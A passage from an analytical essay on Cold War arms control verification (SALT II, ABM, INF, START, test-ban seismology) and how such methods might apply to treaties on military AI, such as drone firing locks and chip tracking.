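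Limits on silos also restricted missile size. A state modernising a silo could increase its volume by at most 32 per cent, enough to make it 32 per cent deeper or about 15 per cent wider, but not both. The silo therefore could not hold a missile much bigger than the old one.

These rules did not cover accuracy. A missile with a better guidance computer, or better software in the same computer, still counted as the old type if its dimensions stayed within the limits. The negotiators could limit a missile's weight, but they had no way to limit improvements to its guidance. This was a large omission because halving a warhead's typical miss distance does about as much against a hardened silo as making its explosion eight times more powerful.

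### Making bombers look different

Bombers posed another problem because aircraft of the same type might or might not carry long-range cruise missiles. SALT II counted every bomber of a type equipped for these missiles against the 1,320 sublimit, unless the bomber had "functionally related observable differences", which were features visible to the other side's satellites that showed it could not carry out that mission. The absence of something the aircraft needed to carry or launch the missiles could qualify, but a different coat of paint would not.

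The same test separated bombers from other aircraft built on the same airframe. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used to refuel other planes. It promised to alter them visibly within six months of the treaty taking effect, so American analysts could see that they could not serve as bombers.

For existing bombers such as the B-52, the negotiators accepted a weaker standard under which any external difference was enough, whether or not it affected what the aircraft could carry. The United States later added a curved fairing to the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairing showed which aircraft the Americans had declared as missile carriers, but it didn't stop them from putting cruise missiles on a bomber without one. They would have had to do that work at bases the Soviet Union was watching, on a few hundred large aircraft.

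### Radars that had to face outwards

The ABM Treaty, which kept each country open to the other's missiles, restricted where large early-warning radars could go because they can also help guide interceptors. The negotiators couldn't ban these radars because both countries wanted them. According to a summary of Article VI by NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, new ones had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. Such a radar detects approaching warheads but loses them once they pass overhead towards targets in the interior, which is when a nationwide defence would need to track them.

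The treaty also limited the strength of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million outside the permitted uses. For example, a radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could emit an average of at most 30,000 watts. Satellites could photograph the antenna, and listening stations could pick up its signals.

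One of the exceptions, for radars that track objects in space, led to a dispute. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border it faced, and claimed that it was for space tracking. American instructions for the treaty's third review, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, list its dismantling as a main aim. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. The Americans could not tell the radar's purpose from outside, but they could see its location and the direction it faced, which were the treaty's criteria.

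### A drone that becomes autonomous overnight

Suppose two countries want to keep a person in charge of every drone attack. A remotely piloted drone has a camera, a small computer and a radio link to its pilot. Its owner could install software that recognises vehicles and attacks them without the pilot's approval. The camera, airframe and explosive would stay the same, so a treaty would have to require a physical difference between piloted and autonomous drones, as SALT II did for bombers. There are several differences it could require.

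The two countries could ban onboard processors above a set speed. Inspectors could check compliance by opening a few drones and reading the markings on the chips. The ban would considerably weaken remotely piloted drones too, since they also use processors to stabilise themselves, avoid obstacles and navigate when satellite signals fail. It would be easy to evade, because a technician could swap the circuit board in minutes, or a larger aircraft nearby could do the calculations and send back instructions. The two countries would also have to lower the speed limit regularly, as they would with a limit on training compute. Some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, need very little computing power.

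Requiring a control link would make drones less effective in battle. If a drone has to break off its attack when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio, and armies want autonomy partly to prevent this. The rule would also give little assurance of compliance, because an inspector can confirm that the drone has an antenna but not that its software waits for a signal before attacking. In SALT II's terms, the antenna is an observable difference that isn't functionally related to whether the drone can attack without a signal.

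A lock in the firing circuit would come closer. Lamberth and Scharre suggest building permitted functions into hardware, such as memory that nobody can rewrite. The drone's detonator could then stay disconnected until a fixed chip received a coded signal from the pilot. New software could still steer the drone into a target but could not set off the explosive. To remove the lock, the owner would have to rewire each drone, which is slower than sending an update to the whole fleet. But the army would still be vulnerable to jamming, and the chip could confirm only that a signal had arrived. A computer at the ground station could send the code automatically, without anyone looking at the target.

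Inspectors could also monitor a weapon's software. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices on the weapon that would alert inspectors to any change, but the technology doesn't yet exist in a form both sides would trust. They also warn that a routine update just before a conflict could trigger an alert and make the other side suspect cheating.

SALT II contains a cruder precedent that may be more useful. Its negotiators distinguished armed pilotless aircraft from unarmed ones, without trying to judge how sophisticated their flight was. An unarmed pilotless aircraft was exempt from the cruise missile rules only if its external design set it apart. If either side had tested or deployed one aircraft of a type with weapons, the whole type counted as armed. The treaty also banned converting unarmed pilotless aircraft into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. A modern version could cover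 large armed drones, whether or not they were autonomous, because weapon bays and mounts on large aircraft are visible. Small drones would be harder to cover, since almost any of them can carry a grenade.

### Which AI capabilities leave a visible trace?

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on how the nuclear rules worked.

| Capability | Visible feature a rule could use | What the rule would miss |
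|---|---|---|
| Long-range attack by large drones | Wingspan, weapon mounts, bases | How the drone chooses targets |
| Launching a large swarm at once | Purpose-built launch vehicles and racks | Drones launched by hand or from ordinary lorries |
| Training the largest models | Data centres and their power supply | Smaller models and later military adaptation |
| Autonomous ships' conduct near other vessels | Their movements at sea | Different behaviour after a software update |
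| Attacking without human approval | A lock in the firing circuit, visible only to inspectors | Automatic approval from the ground |
| Advising commanders or finding software flaws | None | Almost everything |

The first three capabilities need large equipment, so a rule can limit the equipment. Lamberth and Scharre suggest agreeing on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels. This is closer to the radar rule, because it would apply to how a system is used where others can watch. A navy could change its ships' behaviour with a software update, but other navies would see the change the next time their ships met.

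The last two need little more than different instructions for machines that armed forces already own. SALT II could limit a missile's weight but not its accuracy for the same reason. A treaty could still cover these two by limiting the whole class of machine, but that would mean giving up uses that nobody objected to. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties limited or banned entire classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. Armed forces might accept that loss for one class of large drone, but they are very unlikely to accept it for the general-purpose computers that run decision-support software.

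## How was compliance checked, and how could it be checked for military AI?

American Corona satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, almost twelve years before there was a missile treaty for them to check. Each satellite dropped its film in a parachuted capsule for an aircraft to catch over the Pacific. The first successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights together, but its pictures showed little smaller than about ten metres across. By the late 1960s the cameras could pick out objects of about two metres, and analysts could count missile silos while crews were still digging them. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962.

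The 1972 agreements turned this spying into an accepted way of checking a treaty. In both Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement, each side promised to check the other with its own "national technical means", not to interfere with the other's equipment (for example, by blinding a satellite), and not to deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification. In practice, national technical means were satellites, radars and listening posts, though the treaties named none of them and the United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

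The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, so its limits were open to dispute. The Soviet Union later complained about shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during building work, and the two governments discussed the complaint in a private commission created under the ABM Treaty.

According to Baker, these agreements authorised no other method because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies. Satellites can pass over a country without its permission.

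### Lists, serial numbers and inspectors

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned missiles that were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to check compliance. The two countries exchanged lists of every missile's location, notified each other when they moved or destroyed one, and sent inspectors to compare the lists with what was there. START I extended this system to long-range missiles.

A list is useful even if the state that wrote it is lying. Baker points out that a national total is hard to disprove, because a rival would have to find a large share of the missiles. A single visit can disprove a list broken down by site. If a state declares 40 missiles at a base and an inspector counts 41, the declaration is false, regardless of how many missiles are elsewhere. Serial numbers make it harder to show inspectors the same missile at two bases, or to replace a missing one with a substitute.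 Notifications also make satellite images more useful, since a convoy that nobody announced is worth asking about.

Inspectors used mostly simple tools, such as tape measures. At three missile plants, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked everything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but they were not allowed inside. Simple tools were not enough to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, and Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

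New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its front end. A soft cover hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count the shapes underneath.

A few inspections can deter cheating if the host doesn't know which missiles the inspectors will choose. Suppose a state has put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles a year at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) in the first year and 88 per cent by the end of the second. A state with only one or two overloaded missiles would probably avoid detection, but it would gain very little.

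These checks depended on both countries' continued consent. START I let a country suspend almost the whole system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, because neither side would risk the survival of its weapons to keep inspectors informed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia formally halted New START inspections in August 2022, and that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas the following June. Both countries said they would still respect the limits. They could still count silos by satellite, but they could not check how many warheads were on a missile.

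### How well did it work?

Baker reviewed three classes of nuclear agreement: those that stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, the American–Soviet limits, and the test bans. In each class, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure.

The original NPT safeguards were weaker, and they did fail. Under them, the IAEA checked the plants that a country declared and had very little power to look anywhere else. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under these rules without the IAEA noticing. Iraq did part of the work in buildings next to plants that inspectors were visiting. It came close to building a bomb, and the world learned how close only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

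The negotiators knew they were leaving this gap. Some thought intelligence agencies would find any secret plant, others that most countries couldn't build one, and others that governments would never let inspectors roam. After Iraq, states agreed on an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to suspect sites almost anywhere in a country that accepts it. The agency still relies heavily on tips. Baker looks at four countries where it investigated secret facilities, and in three of them it learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies.

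The good record of the stronger systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because few states have tested them. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that may have pursued a weapon while the Additional Protocol applied to it. Neither superpower is known to have tried to keep far more missiles than a treaty allowed. The one serious allegation of secret cheating under the INF, START I and New START systems is the 2014 American complaint about a Russian missile. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so if the complaint was correct, American intelligence found the violation without inspectors' help. Undetected cheating would also be missing from the record, although Baker argues that states with new nuclear weapons usually want others to know.

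Researchers at Uppsala University have tried to measure how demanding such systems are. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspections happen automatically, and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8. (The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party, until defectors exposed it.)

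Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks because they had similar forces to offer for inspection. Agreements among many countries had weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons.

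The scores come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and use weights the researchers chose themselves. They measure what a treaty's text requires, not how well the treaty works. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.4, although it lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time. New START came second, but its inspections stopped within a decade of its entry into force. The finding that two evenly matched rivals accept stricter checks is more believable than any single score because it also fits the history of SALT, where agreement came as the two sides reached parity.

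### Monitoring that helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the problem inspectors posed in 1946, when they could have found targets as well as violations, is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and a rival watches it. Leaving out their discounting of future gains, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

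[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, G is what success is worth compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war. The rival can offer this value as a reward for compliance and withdraw it if it discovers cheating. If the attempt succeeds, the rival discovers it because the new weapons become known. If the attempt fails, the rival's satellites and spies detect it with probability τ.

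Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent. The temptation is then 5, and the agreement holds if the rival would detect an unsuccessful attempt at least 44 per cent of the time. If λ is 20 per cent, the temptation rises to 11 while the expected loss can't exceed 10, so even certain detection is not enough. Silos and battleships had a low λ because they took so long to build that a rival could respond before they were finished. A software update that makes a whole drone fleet autonomous overnight has a high λ, so a ban would be stable only if the update brought little advantage.

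Inspectors can raise the chance of detecting violations where satellites and spies provide too little information. But if the access inspectors need would also make an attack attractive, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. The UN wanted to be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, and he mostly had. But the United States was also trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who investigated it thoroughly would have learned how to reach him. He obstructed them, and they could not establish that the weapons programme had ended. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide, which led to the 2003 war. Inspections before 1991 had also failed, because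 they missed the programme while it was active.

The years between the world wars offer a closer parallel with AI. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard and spies could follow the work. They failed to limit aircraft, because the same factories could make airliners or bombers. Only intrusive inspection would have shown what a country was building, and Britain refused it. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low their stocks had run, and that France would stop believing Britain could defend it. A government that has exaggerated its military AI would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

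Coe and Vaynman's theory is more useful for explaining these cases than for prediction, because governments can change their minds about how dangerous inspection is. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that INF inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept this on its own territory. The Soviet leadership eventually decided that its generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Negotiators also found safer methods, such as a sensor at a factory gate that showed only whether a missile was of the banned type. These methods helped, but so did Gorbachev's willingness to overrule his generals, and the theory doesn't predict when a leader will do that.

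### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of this problem depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and on how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Being dual-use can't by itself rule out arms control, because almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. Control is hardest when the two versions look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then have to look more closely, and doing so exposes many unrelated secrets.

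The table applies both theories to nuclear weapons and to the three layers of military AI. The ratings are judgments.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How far has it spread through the economy? | What might inspectors learn that helps an enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear missiles | Yes | Hardly at all | Locations and technical details, which simple precautions can mostly protect |
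| Uranium and plutonium plants | Partly | One industry | Little at civilian plants, more at military ones |
| Autonomous weapons | Often for large ones, rarely for small drones | Widely, through commercial drones and parts | How the weapon finds targets and how to deceive it |
| Decision support | No | It runs on ordinary servers | War plans, intelligence sources and commanders' habits |
| General-purpose models | No | Almost everywhere | Models worth stealing and flaws worth attacking |

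Nuclear missiles are among the easiest weapons to inspect, so the treaties that limited them are weak evidence that inspection would work for military AI. AI decision support would be among the hardest systems to inspect, because checking that a person really decides whether to fire would mean watching a rival's command post at work, which no government is likely to allow. Inspection is more promising for large autonomous aircraft and ships, at least for rules about their number or where they are based.

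### What outsiders can see of AI

Power lines, cooling equipment and heat can all reveal a large data centre. Analysts already use heat to look for secret uranium plants, with infrared sensors or by spotting roofs where snow doesn't settle. The supply of advanced chips is also fairly visible. Armed forces parade and export their larger drones, and their enemies take apart the ones they capture.

Inspectors would learn less from visiting a data centre than from visiting a nuclear plant. At a nuclear plant, IAEA inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find particles of uranium that shouldn't be there. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing a forbidden computation from a permitted one. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that fits on a portable drive. A government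 could show inspectors one version of its targeting software and use another.

The degree of human control is even harder to observe. Two armies can use the same drone and screen, but operators in one may study each target while operators in the other approve a hundred an hour. Only each army has the records that would show how its operators work, and it could edit them.

### Counting chips and checking their work

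For AI, Baker proposes tracking where the advanced chips are and building a mechanism into them that shows how their owners have used them.

Accounting for chips would copy nuclear practice. States would declare where their advanced chips are, and inspectors would compare the declarations with factory output and with serial numbers in data centres. Baker considers three ways to cheat: diverting new chips to a secret site, running a secret site undetected, and tampering with chips at a declared one. Inspectors would have a different check for each, such as following chips from the factory, acting on intelligence tips, or opening a sample of machines.

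Random sampling would keep the work manageable. If an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, inspectors who test 230 chips at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, provided their test always works. The required sample size is almost the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Baker roughly estimates that such inspections would cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which is small next to the price of a large data centre.

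For the second part, Baker relies on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. It works in four steps:

1. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each large training run, including the data and settings.
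3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a recorded run.
4. To test a record, they have a short stretch of the training repeated on a computer both sides trust, and check that it produces the same fingerprint.

If this worked, it would play the same role for software as the sensor at the factory gate did for missiles, letting inspectors confirm that the training followed the rules without seeing the model. A secret data centre would defeat it, so the chip accounts have to be complete as well as correct, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

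None of this is ready to use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an assessment that such chip mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and install. It also describes a more ambitious design, a programmable device that would not run any computation the parties had forbidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks so that no single device has to be perfect. Some are security features inside chips, some are monitoring devices attached to them, and others depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips, ruling out large training runs and authenticating tests of a model as separate problems, and solving one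 doesn't solve the others.

Research in 2026 was still mostly about whether the technology could work. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) examines technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It also excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, so it remains unclear whether a state could use those to get round the rules.

Locating chips is the most advanced part. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long its signals take to reach a server. But the politics are already difficult. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. China and the United States would probably each distrust a monitoring device designed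 in the other country, so they would have to develop it together or let each other take it apart.

### How far does Baker's optimism reach?

Baker calls his conclusion "qualified optimism". He asks whether the main objections that states raised to nuclear inspection would be worse for AI. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Companies might fear for their secrets, but nuclear companies had the same fear and accepted inspectors under strict rules. Each time, he concludes that, with preparation, the difficulty would be no greater than one that some nuclear verification system overcame.

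This argument shows that each objection can be overcome on its own, but not that one system could overcome them all. The superpowers opened their missile bases to each other, but only two countries were involved and they had no industry to protect there. The IAEA inspects a worldwide civilian industry, but it doesn't count the nuclear powers' bombs. A check on AI training would have to deal with both commercial secrets and military rivalry at the same site. Baker expects states to accept less expense and disruption for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the danger more seriously.

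He recommends that researchers develop secure ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and that governments set up a limited system early, then expand it when they get the chance. Nuclear inspection grew this way. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Wan and colleagues also expect AI agreements to begin with lighter duties, such as reporting and checks triggered by a specific event. The two governments could start by declaring their largest civilian data centres, which satellites can see anyway.

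A limited system would leave out most military AI. Checks on the large-scale training that Baker has in mind might detect the development of the most powerful general-purpose models, but they would miss an army that adapts an existing model on a few machines or trains a small model to recognise tanks. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 100,000 H100 chips busy for 29 days. If the tank model took 10²¹ FLOP, one H100 could train it in the same time, and inspectors would have to find that chip among the millions in ordinary use.

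## Why did weapons tests matter, and does military AI have an equivalent?

Satellites and inspectors mostly look for weapons that a country has already built, but detecting a test can give earlier warning. A government won't rely on a hydrogen bomb or a long-range missile until its designers have tested one, and they can rarely do so without other countries noticing. Negotiators therefore sought limits on tests, which could slow the development of new weapons and which rivals could check from thousands of kilometres away.

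### How much testing does a weapon need?

Long-range missiles need many test flights to become reliable. 38 North's *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* (2019) compares the flight records of early American and Soviet missiles. On average, they failed more often than they succeeded in their first ten launches, then succeeded in 74 per cent of the next ten. Their reliability began to improve steadily only after about 16 launches.

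North Korea had then flown its two types of ICBM only three times between them. 38 North assumes that such a missile would work 40 per cent of the time. If North Korea fired three, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). With more testing and 80 per cent reliability, two missiles would give it a 96 per cent chance. These figures assume that each missile fails for its own reasons. A design fault that they all share could stop every one, and only more flights would reveal it. A few unreliable missiles may still deter an enemy, but nobody could plan a first strike with them, since that requires nearly every missile to work. (North Korea's halt to testing was voluntary, and it resumed long-range tests in 2022.)

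Simple nuclear bombs need less testing than advanced ones. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats an earlier finding that small or hidden tests would not let inexperienced countries master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing. A test ban therefore mainly holds back advanced designs. It has little effect on existing arsenals, and the council found that the United States had become better at maintaining its warheads without explosions than experts had expected in 2002. The United States had more than a thousand past tests to learn from, so a ban suits it better than it suits a newcomer.

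Design work also continues while tests stop. The superpowers halted tests from late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with its most extensive series yet. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that an American panel thought Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. The American government had not let its laboratories buy cable, in case the purchases looked like preparation for a test.

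### The conference of 1958

In July 1958, scientists from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They easily agreed on how to detect explosions in the air, which leave radioactive debris. The CIA's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* records their conclusion that ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion at altitudes up to 10 kilometres by collecting fallout 5 to 20 days later.

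Underground explosions were harder to monitor because only seismic waves would reach the outside world. The experts had data from only one contained nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. The only method they accepted for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires, so they didn't want the host country to run the stations alone.

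The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. Its designer expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, but the two sides did not agree on who could send them.

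### Small and muffled explosions

The agreement began to break down within months. In January 1959, American negotiators announced that new underground tests, the Hardtack II series, had shown the system would work only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who led the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* cautions that even the combined data came from a small sample. Only two of the eight Hardtack II explosions had produced useful seismic records.

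Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then described a way to cheat. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Soviet delegates were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a treaty was studying how to evade it. The physics was sound, but the engineering was difficult. An American project to dig a cavity for a 100-ton explosion was supposed to take one year and cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had exceeded that budget and hadn't started digging.

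Officials also greatly overestimated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. In 1959, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that the true number was approximately zero. Seismologists later found that, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, shallow earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. By the late 1960s, this gave them the monitoring ability that the United States had wanted in 1963.

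In the winter of 1962–63, Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a test ban, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 therefore left out underground tests and contained no verification measures. Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the superpowers' weapons programmes.

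Pessimism about monitoring AI could be as mistaken as pessimism about seismology was in 1959. But seismology improved because governments paid for it. Before 1960, the United States spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The panel on seismic improvement recommended about $18 million a year for better monitoring, which the government provided.

### How seismologists estimate a yield

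For explosions in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

Magnitude is logarithmic, so each additional whole unit means a signal ten times stronger. The formula suits old, stable parts of the continents, including much of North America and Eurasia. In Nevada, where the crust is more active and weakens the waves, magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield).

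| Yield | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.97 | 4.49 |
| 20 kilotons | 5.43 | 4.97 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 |

A five-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk looks like a 20-kiloton explosion in Nevada. This difference mattered after 1974, when the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula to estimate the yield of a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test would have gotten about 470 kilotons and reported a serious violation.

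The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Eight had not ratified it when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia's withdrawal later that year raised the number to nine. But the treaty's monitoring network of about 300 stations has been working for years. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously to an international centre, and 120 auxiliary ones supply data on request. Other stations detect low-frequency sound in the air, detect sound in the oceans, or collect radioactive particles, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

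The primary stations should detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. By the Semipalatinsk formula, that corresponds to an explosion of only about 25 tons, although extrapolating so far is risky. According to Khalturin and colleagues, a fully muffled test of about five kilotons would register between 3 and 3.5, so the network might miss it, but a government could not be sure of that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) quotes the National Academy of Sciences' judgment that any potential tester "would have to be concerned about being detected". Baker found no clear violation of any test-ban treaty.

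### Listening to missiles

A missile under test radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers, including its acceleration and the moment each stage separates. The engineers depend on these signals because they may recover little of the missile. The other side's ships, aircraft and ground stations can record the same signals, while its radars track the missile and its warheads. SALT II made this monitoring easier by naming each side's ICBM test ranges and requiring advance notice of launches that would go beyond the launching country's borders or put two or more ICBMs in flight at once.

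Without telemetry, outsiders learn much less. 38 North notes that nobody outside North Korea could fully judge how its ICBMs had performed. North Korea may not have known either, because its ground stations could not see the last 20 kilometres of a warhead's descent.

SALT II let each side encrypt its test telemetry unless this impeded verification, according to the text archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The rule invited disputes because only the side that encrypted a signal knew what it contained. The other side also had a reason to keep its complaints vague, since naming a missing reading would reveal how well it could intercept the rest. When Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, he cited Soviet encryption as one of the violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

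START I replaced this with a much stricter rule. It banned encrypting or jamming telemetry, sending it in a narrow beam, or dropping the data to the ground in a capsule, with 11 exceptions a year for encryption and capsules. The two sides also exchanged flight data, which each could compare with its own recordings.

### Is a large training run like a nuclear test?

A nuclear test explosion shows designers how their weapon performs, and it also shakes the ground, which other countries can detect. With AI, the performance data and the detectable signs mostly come from different events. Training a very large model uses a great deal of electricity but doesn't by itself show how well the model would perform in war. The trials that would show this can often run on a few machines in an ordinary server room.

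The power demand is easy to estimate. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations each second. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Nvidia's specifications list a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Assuming cooling adds roughly a tenth, though this varies between sites, the total is 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The whole run would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would need less power.

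Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site of that size, but the developer can make it less conspicuous. Taking 180 days would halve the power needed, and ten linked sites would need only 4.5 megawatts each, though coordinating them would slow the work. A bomb designer can't do anything similar, because a bomb has to release its energy in about a millionth of a second.

A more basic problem is that electricity use doesn't show what a model is for. Seismologists once had a similar worry about monitoring the CTBT. Industrial countries use about five million tons of chemical explosives a year, and seismologists feared that mining blasts would swamp the signals from small nuclear tests. Khalturin and colleagues found that the number of detectable blasts was about a hundredth of what such figures suggested, because mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, which makes a much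 weaker signal than one large explosion. Civilian and military training runs don't differ in this way. The chips in a large run often pause and resume together, so its power use may fluctuate in a way that distinguishes training from serving customers. But batteries can smooth out the fluctuations, and training a chatbot could produce the same pattern as training a targeting system.

Seismologists can also estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude because they have records of explosions with known yields. They are still refining the method, and *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) derives a new formula from announced Soviet yields. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating military capability from a data center's power in megawatts.

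### Simulations, trials, exercises and war

Armed forces can simulate thousands of drone battles without any outward sign. Simulations also helped the United States do without nuclear test explosions, but only because designers could check the results against records of past explosions. Drone simulations need similar checks, so developers still have a reason to test outdoors. A system that recognises simulated tanks may fail to recognise real ones in smoke or snow.

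Outsiders can see only part of what happens in a large outdoor drone trial. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. An observer might have counted them, but could not easily have told whether they were coordinating with one another or following preloaded routes, as thousands of drones do in commercial light shows. A better sign of autonomy would be a drone that keeps chasing a moving target while jammers block its radio. Even then, a pilot might be steering it through a fibre-optic cable, as many pilots have done in Ukraine. An army could also hide the most revealing trials by running them with three drones in a closed hangar.

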